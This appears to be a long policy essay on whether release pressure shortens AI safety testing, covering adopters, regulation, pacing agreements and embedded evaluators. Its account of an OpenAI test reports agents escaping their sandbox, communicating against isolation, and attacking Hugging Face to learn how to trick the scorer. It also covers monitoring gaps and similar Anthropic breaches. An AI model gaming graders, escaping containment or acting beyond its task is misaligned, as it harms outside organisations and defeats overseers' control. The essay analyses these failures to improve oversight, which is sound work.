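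One of those reasons was that many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The scoring also gave agents no reason to admit failure. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors found that an agent received the same failing mark for saying it could not answer as for cheating that the grader caught, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*. OpenAI could have checked for both problems before starting the test.

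### What OpenAI was not watching

OpenAI already had software that flags signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack. The software would not have changed the model's scores, because it only monitors, unlike the filters that the company had switched off for the tests.

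The company later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This test favours the system, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind. Better evidence comes from a live case in September, when a model in training reached the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But a review that month found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected at the time, DT Next reports.

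On 27 June, someone looked at an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects responders who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Under the new approach, the staff on call on 27 June would probably have had to pause the test, provided that OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe.

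OpenAI published two accounts on the same day. The technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter summary says they "should have".

### What METR checked

OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company instead of the planned two. After their first drafts pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI asked them back twice and gave them more data. In the end, they had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

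METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack served no purpose. Some agents had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task before they took part.

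METR's findings support OpenAI's description of the agents but not its description of its own decisions. Their agreement excluded the safeguards, the earlier incidents in training, and OpenAI's investigation and response. As a result, no independent party has published a check of who knew what in May and June, which matters most for deciding the cause. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting choices.

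California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the attack was foreseeable because the company knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times but made only 27 of those cases public (SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*). OpenAI denies neglecting security and says that every large developer faces such risks, Inc. Russia reports.

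### More days of testing, or more days without it

On the evidence so far, poor monitoring and unheeded warnings led to the attack on Hugging Face. Staff had seen the behaviour, so existing methods could detect it. OpenAI had planned to measure whether the models could hack, but it did not build a test of whether they would attack systems outside their task until after the attack. If the two employees who had warned executives about monitoring are right that release dates took priority, the schedule contributed to the failure by leaving the tests poorly monitored, without shortening them.

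Running ExploitGym for longer would have made things worse. OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. Suppose that each day of a badly contained test carries a 2% chance of a serious escape. The risk is then about 10% for a test of five working days and about 33% for one of 20. An evaluator who asks for the longer test to get better evidence about the model also unknowingly triples the risk to outsiders.

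More time could have helped if OpenAI had used it to keep the test switched off. The test restarted on 7 July, and another week's pause might have given someone enough time to connect the outage with the sightings in May and the alert in June. A developer in a hurry is probably even less willing to pause for a week than to spend a week testing, because a pause produces no results.

OpenAI had tested this sandbox, but the agents escaped through weaknesses nobody had known about. The company has since concluded that isolated environments alone cannot contain its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It now combines isolation with monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

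### Similar incidents at other developers

Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed that their models escaped from tests in 2026 and attacked other computer systems without the companies' knowledge. Three Anthropic models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, about three months or more after the earliest case.

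In each company, then, the model was doing something that its developer could have seen on its own machines but missed. A longer test would not have corrected a wrong setting or provided someone to read the logs. One explanation is the scale of the work. According to Fortune, as summarised by Financiarul, developers run tens of thousands of training exercises at the same time and leave much of the checking to other AI models. Fortune counts more than 100 such incidents across the industry. That total is weak evidence of which company is the most careless, because a developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that does not.

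OpenAI still has the largest known number of such incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, told the New York Times that this was "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI, which he thought had very bad security and sloppy training methods, but that other companies were not much better. According to The Decoder, METR wants all developers to log these incidents and investigate what caused the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. The four questions could then be asked of many more cases. For now, neither the GPT-4o update nor the Hugging Face attack is a clear example of a good test that a developer had too little time to finish. Such examples may exist, but outsiders could recognise one only if the developer published what it had planned to test and how much of it was unfinished.

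### Learning from release

Some failures appear only when many people use a model, which gives developers a serious argument for releasing it before they have tested everything. OpenAI says that its tests will never catch every problem and that real use helps it spot subtle ones, such as changes in tone. After the GPT-4o update, the company recognised how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Testers cannot write a test for a use they do not know about. Two days of ordinary use also made clear a problem that all of OpenAI's tests had missed.

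A small first release can reveal the same failures while harming fewer people. Suppose a failure seriously affects one user in 10,000. If a developer releases the model to 100 million people at once, the failure affects about 10,000 of them. If the developer starts with 100,000 people, it affects about ten, and the developer can then write a test for it and run that test on every later model. More laboratory testing before release might never have revealed the failure.

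But OpenAI did begin with a small group in April 2025, and that group liked the model. In a limited release, a developer learns only about what it measures, and people who enjoy a harmful answer will not report it. The argument also applies only to failures that known methods would have missed. It is no excuse for skipping a test that a developer could have run, though a company under pressure to release will be tempted to use it that way.

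Even for failures that testers could not have foreseen, learning from release is reasonable only if the harm is reversible and the developer is monitoring use, can withdraw the model quickly, and has not published its weights (the numbers that make up the model), which would let anyone run a copy. The GPT-4o update met most of these conditions. OpenAI was monitoring early use, had a correction in place on the third day after the rollout began, and could return everyone to the old version because the model ran on its own servers. But the harm was only partly reversible. Although users could get over being flattered, someone who had made a dangerous decision about their health on the model's advice might not recover.

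The Hugging Face incident met almost none of them, even though nobody had released the main model. OpenAI was not watching closely enough and stopped the test a week after the break-in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes how Hugging Face had to detect and contain the attack itself, and reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was behind it. The company could replace its stolen passwords but could not make its private code secret again. It also had not agreed to take part in the experiment, unlike a volunteer who signs up to try an early model.

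After the July attack was discovered, OpenAI could at least lock away the research model's weights and shut down the running copies. If it had published the weights, anyone could have kept using the model that led the attack.

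## How haste passes to the organisations that adopt the models

Most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and other organisations that use someone else's model, as Miriam Vogel, the head of EqualAI, told Axios. Each organisation has to decide whether a model is ready for its own work, relying partly on what the developer had time to find out. It must decide again whenever the developer replaces the model.

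### What only the adopter can test

An insurer, for example, might want a model to read customers' letters and pay small claims. The developer may have tested how well the model reads documents in general, but has never seen the insurer's letters or payment system.

| What the insurer has to assess | Why the developer's tests do not cover it |
|---|---|
| Its data | Old forms, poor scans and the insurer's own abbreviations may not appear in any public test |
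| Its users | Some customers will exaggerate a claim, or hide instructions to the model in a letter |
| Its tools | The model has to work with the insurer's own software, which may contain out-of-date records |
| The model's permissions | The insurer decides whether the model drafts a payment or makes it |
| The consequences of an error | The insurer knows best what a wrong payment costs and whether it can get the money back |

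A model's permissions can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose the insurer's model misreads 1% of 20,000 letters a week, which makes 200 errors. If staff check every payment and catch nine errors out of ten, 20 get through. If the insurer lets the same model make payments on its own, all 200 get through.

Even a simple comparison of two models takes time. If a new model misread 2% of letters instead of 1%, the insurer would need to run about 2,300 letters through each model for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Someone must first work out the correct answer for each letter, which takes 23 working days at 100 letters a day. The insurer can reuse those answers for the next model, so later tests should be much quicker unless the letters or the task have changed.

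### What the adopter takes from the developer

A test of this size is too small to find rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 letters has about a 2% chance of turning up among 2,300, so the insurer relies on the developer to have looked for it. If the developer's test was too short, the insurer will probably miss the failure too. In normal use, the insurer would see it about once every five weeks and might dismiss each case as a fluke. A thousand adopters of the same size would have about 200 cases a week between them, but nobody would see the pattern unless they shared their records.

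A system card helps an adopter only if the developer has published it by the time the adopter has to decide, and the adopter can easily overlook anything the developer did not test. For example, before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, a clinic whose staff used ChatGPT could have read all of OpenAI's test results without learning about the model's sycophancy.

Benchmark scores can also come from a different version of the model than the one an organisation adopts. In November 2026, OpenAI put a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for everyday conversation into ChatGPT's main Chat tab. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had given a good score to the version that software developers use, as unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026) points out. An organisation that adopted the Chat version on the strength of the model's name alone would have relied on the developer version's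 score.

Adopters also need to run a new test when the new model has better scores. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.2 followed instructions in especially difficult prompts 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for GPT-6. On a test of 1,000 prompts, GPT-6 would have handled 625 correctly and GPT-6.2 would have failed 219. In the worst case, GPT-6 would have handled all 219 of those correctly, so more than a third of what used to work would now fail. The real share is surely much smaller, but an adopter can't tell from the two percentages whether its own task is among the new failures.

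The developer's terms also determine how long an adopter has to test a replacement for a retired model. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from its API, the interface through which customers' software uses its models. Specialised variants get three months and previews as little as two weeks, and OpenAI can act faster for safety or legal reasons. It says the notice gives customers time to evaluate and test the replacement.

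People who use the models inside ChatGPT have had much less notice. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. The company had already withdrawn GPT-4o once and brought it back, partly because some paying users said they needed more time to move their work to another model.

### Eight weeks to approve, 25 weeks to use

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 (MacRumors, *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains*, 24 April 2026). In mid-September, Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that OpenAI would remove the model from those three products on 14 October but keep it in the API. That gave it just under 25 weeks in ChatGPT.

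The next table shows how much of those 25 weeks an adopter has left if it normally needs eight weeks to approve a model:

| What the adopter does | Weeks of assessment | Weeks of approved use |
|---|---|---|
| Starts on release day | 8 | 17 |
| Starts on release day, finds a fault and needs four more weeks | 12 | 13 |
| Starts six weeks after release | 8 | 11 |
| Starts on release day and cuts the assessment to three weeks | 3 | 22 |

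A careful assessment costs more per week of use when a model has a short lifetime. If the eight weeks of work cost $100,000, the adopter pays about $5,900 for each of the 17 weeks of approved use. If the model lasted a year, the adopter would pay about $2,300 for each of 44 weeks. An adopter that expects to start again in a few months has more reason to test lightly, even if nobody tells it to hurry.

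An adopter can keep using the old model while it tests the new one, as long as both are available. OpenAI says it will generally retire models that are "two generations back", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*, so the old and new models are both available for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the replacements OpenAI suggested for GPT-5.5, came out in July, at least ten weeks before OpenAI was due to retire GPT-5.5. An adopter that started testing immediately could have finished in time.

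An adopter that waited for news of GPT-5.5's retirement would have had only about four weeks to assess a replacement. If it had started an eight-week assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on 16 September, it would have approved the model on 11 November, four weeks after it lost GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since announced that GPT-5.6 Sol will leave ChatGPT on 23 December, so the adopter could have used it for only six weeks after approval.

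Moving to a new model also takes work beyond testing. *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* (2026), a Russian news article, lists what OpenAI told customers of its coding tool Codex to update before GPT-5.5 was removed, including workspace settings, custom agents, scheduled tasks and any scripts that named the old model.

Some changes happen without the adopter choosing them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people who had selected "Latest" moved to GPT-6 automatically, while those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol by name kept it. ChatGPT may also switch to a different model when someone reaches a usage limit. A model can also change while keeping its name. The Decoder reports that OpenAI altered the style of GPT-5.5 Instant's answers and removed Canvas, a side panel for editing text and code. Tests run before that update therefore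 covered a slightly different product.

Adopters that use the API have more time. GPT-5 lasted 27 weeks in ChatGPT, but OpenAI planned to keep it in the API for about 70 weeks. However, these adopters need their own software, and some also had to replace their testing tool, because OpenAI said in June 2026 that it would close Evals, the platform they used to test models, on 30 November.

A full assessment is not always worthwhile. If staff only use a model to draft emails that they read before sending, a day of trying it out may be enough. Delaying an upgrade can also reduce safety. In OpenAI's own tests on difficult conversations, GPT-6.2 followed the company's safety policies 91–94% of the time, compared with 77–80% for GPT-6, so an adopter that spent eight more weeks with GPT-6 might have exposed its users to more unsafe answers.

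### What the surveys measure

Large companies are adopting AI agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey. Of those at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling meant that the organisation had gone beyond experiments and pilots. At smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%.

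These figures do not measure how carefully anyone tested the agents. A company that scaled them in 2026 may have spent a year on trials first. The survey relies on what employees report, and McKinsey earns money by advising companies on AI. The survey also groups start-ups with every other organisation with less than $1 billion in revenue, so it cannot show whether venture-backed companies test less. The earlier argument that a company short of cash cannot delay suggests that they might, but that is an inference.

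The survey gives some reason to doubt that caution holds companies back. About 6% of respondents said AI had brought their organisation significant value and at least 5% of its operating profit. These respondents were much more likely than the others to say their organisation was working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions by AI. But that may be because they used AI more widely and had more risks to manage.

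### A company that set out to double its output

Better evidence comes from programming, because software companies keep records of who checked each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a twelve-month target of using AI to double the number of pull requests that each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it is added to the product.

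He and colleagues used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, they estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.46.

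Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by software rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

The staff were still reviewing more than before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. At the reported rates, people reviewed 89 of the 100 and about 211 of the 310. But the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

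The revert rate, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. It should have risen if those changes had been much worse. Developers also didn't open bug fixes more often than new features in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and his colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The automated reviewers may have caught much of what human reviewers would have, or many of the old reviews may have added little.

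The flat revert rate does not rule out slower damage. A security weakness can go unnoticed in a product for years, and code that is hard to maintain causes trouble only when someone has to change it. The share of changes reverted can also look low because the total number of changes grew so fast. The study covered one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, which He and colleagues consider a near-ideal setting for gains in output.

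Three new Anthropic models came out during the study, in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026, but the company's usage logs did not record which model each developer used. If one model had made more mistakes than the one before it, nobody could have identified it from those logs.

Other studies have mixed findings on how closely people check AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest, so people were apparently also reading human-written code less closely. In *On Autopilot?* (2026),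 most of the changes people made with AI in open-source projects received no explicit review.

However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. Both findings can be true if reviewers look at fewer AI-written changes but spend more rounds on each. He et al. found no gap in review coverage when they compared changes by the same developer in the same month.

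These studies measure how people check a model's work, not whether the organisation assessed the model before using it. But an organisation that skips the assessment relies on its staff to notice mistakes in daily use, and at the company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check as before.

### Medical devices and ordinary software

In some industries, regulation limits how far an adopter can cut testing. A US company that builds a model into a medical device generally has to show that the device works as intended before selling it. If the company later changes the software, it has to assess whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the company usually needs a new FDA review.

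Such a company has little use for a model that disappears after 25 weeks, and good reason to choose one it can keep unchanged, for example by running a model with published weights on its own computers. Patients may then wait longer for a better model. The requirement covers only the device, so it does not stop a doctor in the same hospital from using ChatGPT to summarise notes after its model has been replaced with one that nobody there has tested.

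Companies that write ordinary business software rarely face a comparable rule. The company that doubled its output could hand much of its review to software without consulting anyone outside. That may have been reasonable, given that the revert rate stayed flat. But customers bear part of the harm if the decision was wrong, and each extra week of checking puts a company at a greater disadvantage when a competitor has already switched to the newest model.

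## Rules and practices that protect testing time

A rule can protect testing time by setting a minimum number of days, increasing the developer's losses from failure, reducing its losses from delay, or scheduling tests when no release date is near. Most measures adopted so far let the developer decide how many days to test.

### A minimum number of days

The EU's Code of Practice gives the clearest figure for testing time. In a passage that miclchen quotes, it describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations published in 2025, describes the same period as "often necessary", but only for "substantially novel systems". A developer can therefore argue for shorter testing by claiming that its risk is an exception under the Code, or that its model is not novel enough under AEF-1.

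The Code is voluntary too. A company that refuses to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, has to show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A signatory that gives evaluators ten days has not automatically broken the law, but the EU's AI Office could ask why ten days were enough. Signatories may also skip external evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early and find nobody qualified.

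Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, Anthropic's pace in the third quarter, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, nearly five times the $420 million that a four-week delay might cost. A developer that cared only about money would still skip the delay if it thought the chance of the full fine was below about 21%.

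The 20-day figure had little visible effect in its first months. The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and miclchen lists five models released after GPT-5. Outside evaluators had between 3 and 10 weekdays to test them. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". But the list ends before fines became possible, and it does not cover the developers' own tests, which may have lasted longer.

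A developer could also meet a minimum testing period without giving evaluators that much time with the final model. For example, it could hand over a checkpoint 20 business days before release and replace it with the final model 15 business days later. The evaluators would then have only five business days with the model that people will use, and a usage cap could further limit their testing.

A minimum testing period works much better if it also applies to rivals. In the earlier example, a developer that waited four weeks alone cut its lead from seven weeks to three. If its rival must also wait four weeks, the lead stays at seven, though both still lose some revenue.

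### Testing by the US government

In May 2026, the US government announced that a group of experts from several agencies would test advanced models for national-security risks before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to supply versions with few or no safeguards, and Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024, according to the article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The tests cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

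The government did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much time its testers are entitled to or whether a bad result would delay a release. The only documented testing periods for CAISI, the federal centre that oversees the group, are one week each for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The agreements were voluntary, although officials were considering an order that would make testing compulsory. In September, OpenAI was still asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). On 3 December, the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' AI compliance programmes. It emphasises independent testing and covers companies that adopt AI as well as those that develop it. It is not a new criminal law, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate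 Risk* (2026). The guidance could give companies a reason to keep evidence of careful testing, but it does not replace a testing period before release.

*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* also objects to compulsory government tests, arguing that they would slow US developers while foreign rivals carried on, and could help established companies keep out open-source competitors. The first objection is weaker if the government can test quickly, but quick tests are more likely to miss failures.

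### Penalties, audits and insurance

State laws mostly work through disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report on a new advanced model by the time they release it. The report must summarize the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and the role outside evaluators played in it. But the law sets no minimum testing time, so a report based on one week of tests can satisfy it.

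California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A delay might cost Anthropic $15 million a day, so that penalty equals about an hour and a half of delay. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar duties and a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations, equal to about five hours of delay. Neither law sets a number of testing days. Bad publicity or a lawsuit after an accident would probably worry a large developer more than these fines.

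Illinois will add outside audits from 2028. If auditors check a company against its own safety framework, they can protect testing time only where the company has committed to a specific amount of it. For example, a one-day test would break a commitment to spend 20 business days testing the final model, but would satisfy a framework that says only "we test before release".

Some legal duties also apply only when the computing power used to train a model exceeds a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations, uses such thresholds, while its separate Preparedness Framework does not. A developer that learns to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power could fall outside such a law.

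Insurance could make shorter tests more expensive for developers. Trout favours giving insurers a larger role in controlling AI risk, and an insurer that expected to pay for accidents could charge more when tests were incomplete. Suppose a four-week test lowers the chance of a $2 billion claim from 2% to 1%. A fair premium would then fall by $20 million, far less than the $420 million cost of the delay. The saving would cover that cost if the insured damage were $42 billion. Insurance therefore encourages long tests mainly when they reduce the risk of very large disasters, and Anthropic has warned its investors that insurers may be unable to cover those. A developer could also buy less cover, unless the law set a minimum.

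### Waiting together

The economic case for what the industry calls pacing is that a developer loses less by waiting if its rivals also wait. In the earlier release-time model, cutting the daily cost of delay from $5 million to $1 million lengthened the best testing period from 14 days to 46.

By 19 August 2026, the leading AI companies had joined in signing a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei published a more detailed proposal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by a law firm, describes its three steps:

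| Step | What would happen | What had followed by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Independent experts would work inside each company with access like an employee's | Anthropic committed itself to this alone; OpenAI began limited pilots |
| Coordination among democracies | A model that reached a certain ability would have to pass agreed safety checks before further development or release | OpenAI proposed common limits but set no first limit or date |
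| Global coordination | Other governments would join, with inspections to verify compliance | Still the most distant step |

The second step would probably protect testing time best, because a model could not move on until it had passed, however long that took. Amodei also suggested limiting computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Stratechery, a business newsletter, described the proposal as unrealistic and mostly about political control of AI.

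On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to decide when developers should stop. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely pieces. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's figure, given as a logarithm, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to below 2.3.

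Under one proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One advantage is that developers can measure perplexity during training, before anyone has tested what the model can do. But Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. A company could also give a model new abilities through later training or better tools without lowering the underlying model's perplexity.

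The proposal did not specify the safety milestone or who would check that a developer had reached it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Without those details, it could not yet delay any model. By publishing its figures, OpenAI let competitors see how far it had progressed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting that disadvantage and thought the measure was a good candidate.

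### What competition law allows

Developers that agree to wait may break US competition law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or simply limit output, as illegal without weighing their benefits. They judge others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to wait could look like a limit on output, and that if a court treated it as one, a safety motive would be unlikely to make it legal.

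The table below combines the firm's analysis with that in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The last row draws on a European case. All the assessments are approximate because courts decide each case on its facts.

| What developers do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| One developer delays its own model | Low |
| Several share technical warnings about attacks, weaknesses or incidents | Low, if they leave out prices, plans and other sensitive information |
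| Several invest in safety research together but set their own schedules | Moderate; the details matter |
| Several agree on release dates or a slower pace | High |
| Several agree to do no more safety work than a fixed amount | High |

European carmakers ran into the last problem when they cooperated on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. This cost them about $1 billion in fines, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. A shared 20-day minimum for tests could raise the same problem if developers also agreed not to test for longer.

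Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspected that regulation plus an exemption would protect established companies from newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said companies could already work together on genuine safety problems without an exemption.

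Some specialists see more room for agreements. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that existing law protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe, because preventing one increases output in the long run. The department has considered new guidance, and Stanley Woodward, who was leading the division in September, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate, still unresolved on 17 November, over whether such cooperation needs special protection.

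Official guidance would not stop private lawsuits. One filed in September alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development, which could have harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public statements by several executives do not prove a secret agreement, but the case still gives company lawyers a reason to advise against discussing test schedules with rivals.

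Developers can therefore legally wait alone, which is how they lose the most business, but they take a legal risk if they agree to wait together. A government rule that applied to every developer would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company for months doesn't have to fit the whole assessment into the last days before release. After Amodei's essay, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that OpenAI says this also supports its commitment to independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the government and AI companies.

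The pilots last much longer than most earlier access windows. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce will have six weeks. Six weeks is 30 working days, ten times what the UK AI Security Institute had with Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluators can also study things that outsiders with access only to the finished model never see. METR, for example, will use saved checkpoints and monitoring records to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

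Their access still falls well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell the company before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report. OpenAI replied that no standard exists for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

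Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said these conditions made it easy for the company to hide things, and regarded the pilots as a retreat from Altman's promise.

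Mowshowitz notes that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The terms he quotes also don't let an evaluator postpone a release, so an embedded evaluator might see managers shorten a test and only be able to report it later. Transluce and OpenAI hope to carry out a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover, among other things, how test results affect release decisions, and would come closest to showing whether release dates override testing.

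### Moving tests away from the release date

Developers can avoid cutting tests when training runs late by doing some of them during training, on checkpoints. In the earlier schedule, training ran three weeks over and left one week for four weeks of tests. If the developer had already done three weeks of those tests on checkpoints, the remaining week would have been enough, provided the checkpoint results still applied to the final model.

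Safety frameworks have long scheduled some tests during training and after release, as METR found in its comparison. In August 2026, OpenAI went further, saying it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and had paused many tasks until they met its new security rules. OpenAI says it will not charge customers for the computing power its new monitoring uses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

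In its September proposal, OpenAI argued that developers should have to write a safety case before continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aircraft and nuclear power plants already need something similar. Training would wait until the tests were finished, so the developer would learn of problems months before release, when it had promised less to customers and investors.

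OpenAI describes full safety cases as "aspirational" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation is hard, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour. A greater weakness is that if a company approves its own safety case, a weak argument may pass when a rival is close. Safety cases would protect testing time more reliably if an independent body had to accept them, or at least if the company published the questions it left open.

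Testing earlier also creates risks, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The Chinese site ITHome reports that OpenAI now keeps its training environments off the live internet and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A quick stop limits damage only if someone notices the problem and gives the order.

Staged release lets a developer do part of its testing after launch. The developer gives the model to a few selected organisations first, and loses less by delaying the full release because it can earn some money and learn from real use while tests continue. Anthropic first shared Claude Mythos Preview with 50 organisations. When the company wanted to add another 70, the White House objected, partly on national-security grounds. The US government thus influenced the pace of the release without a formal testing rule.

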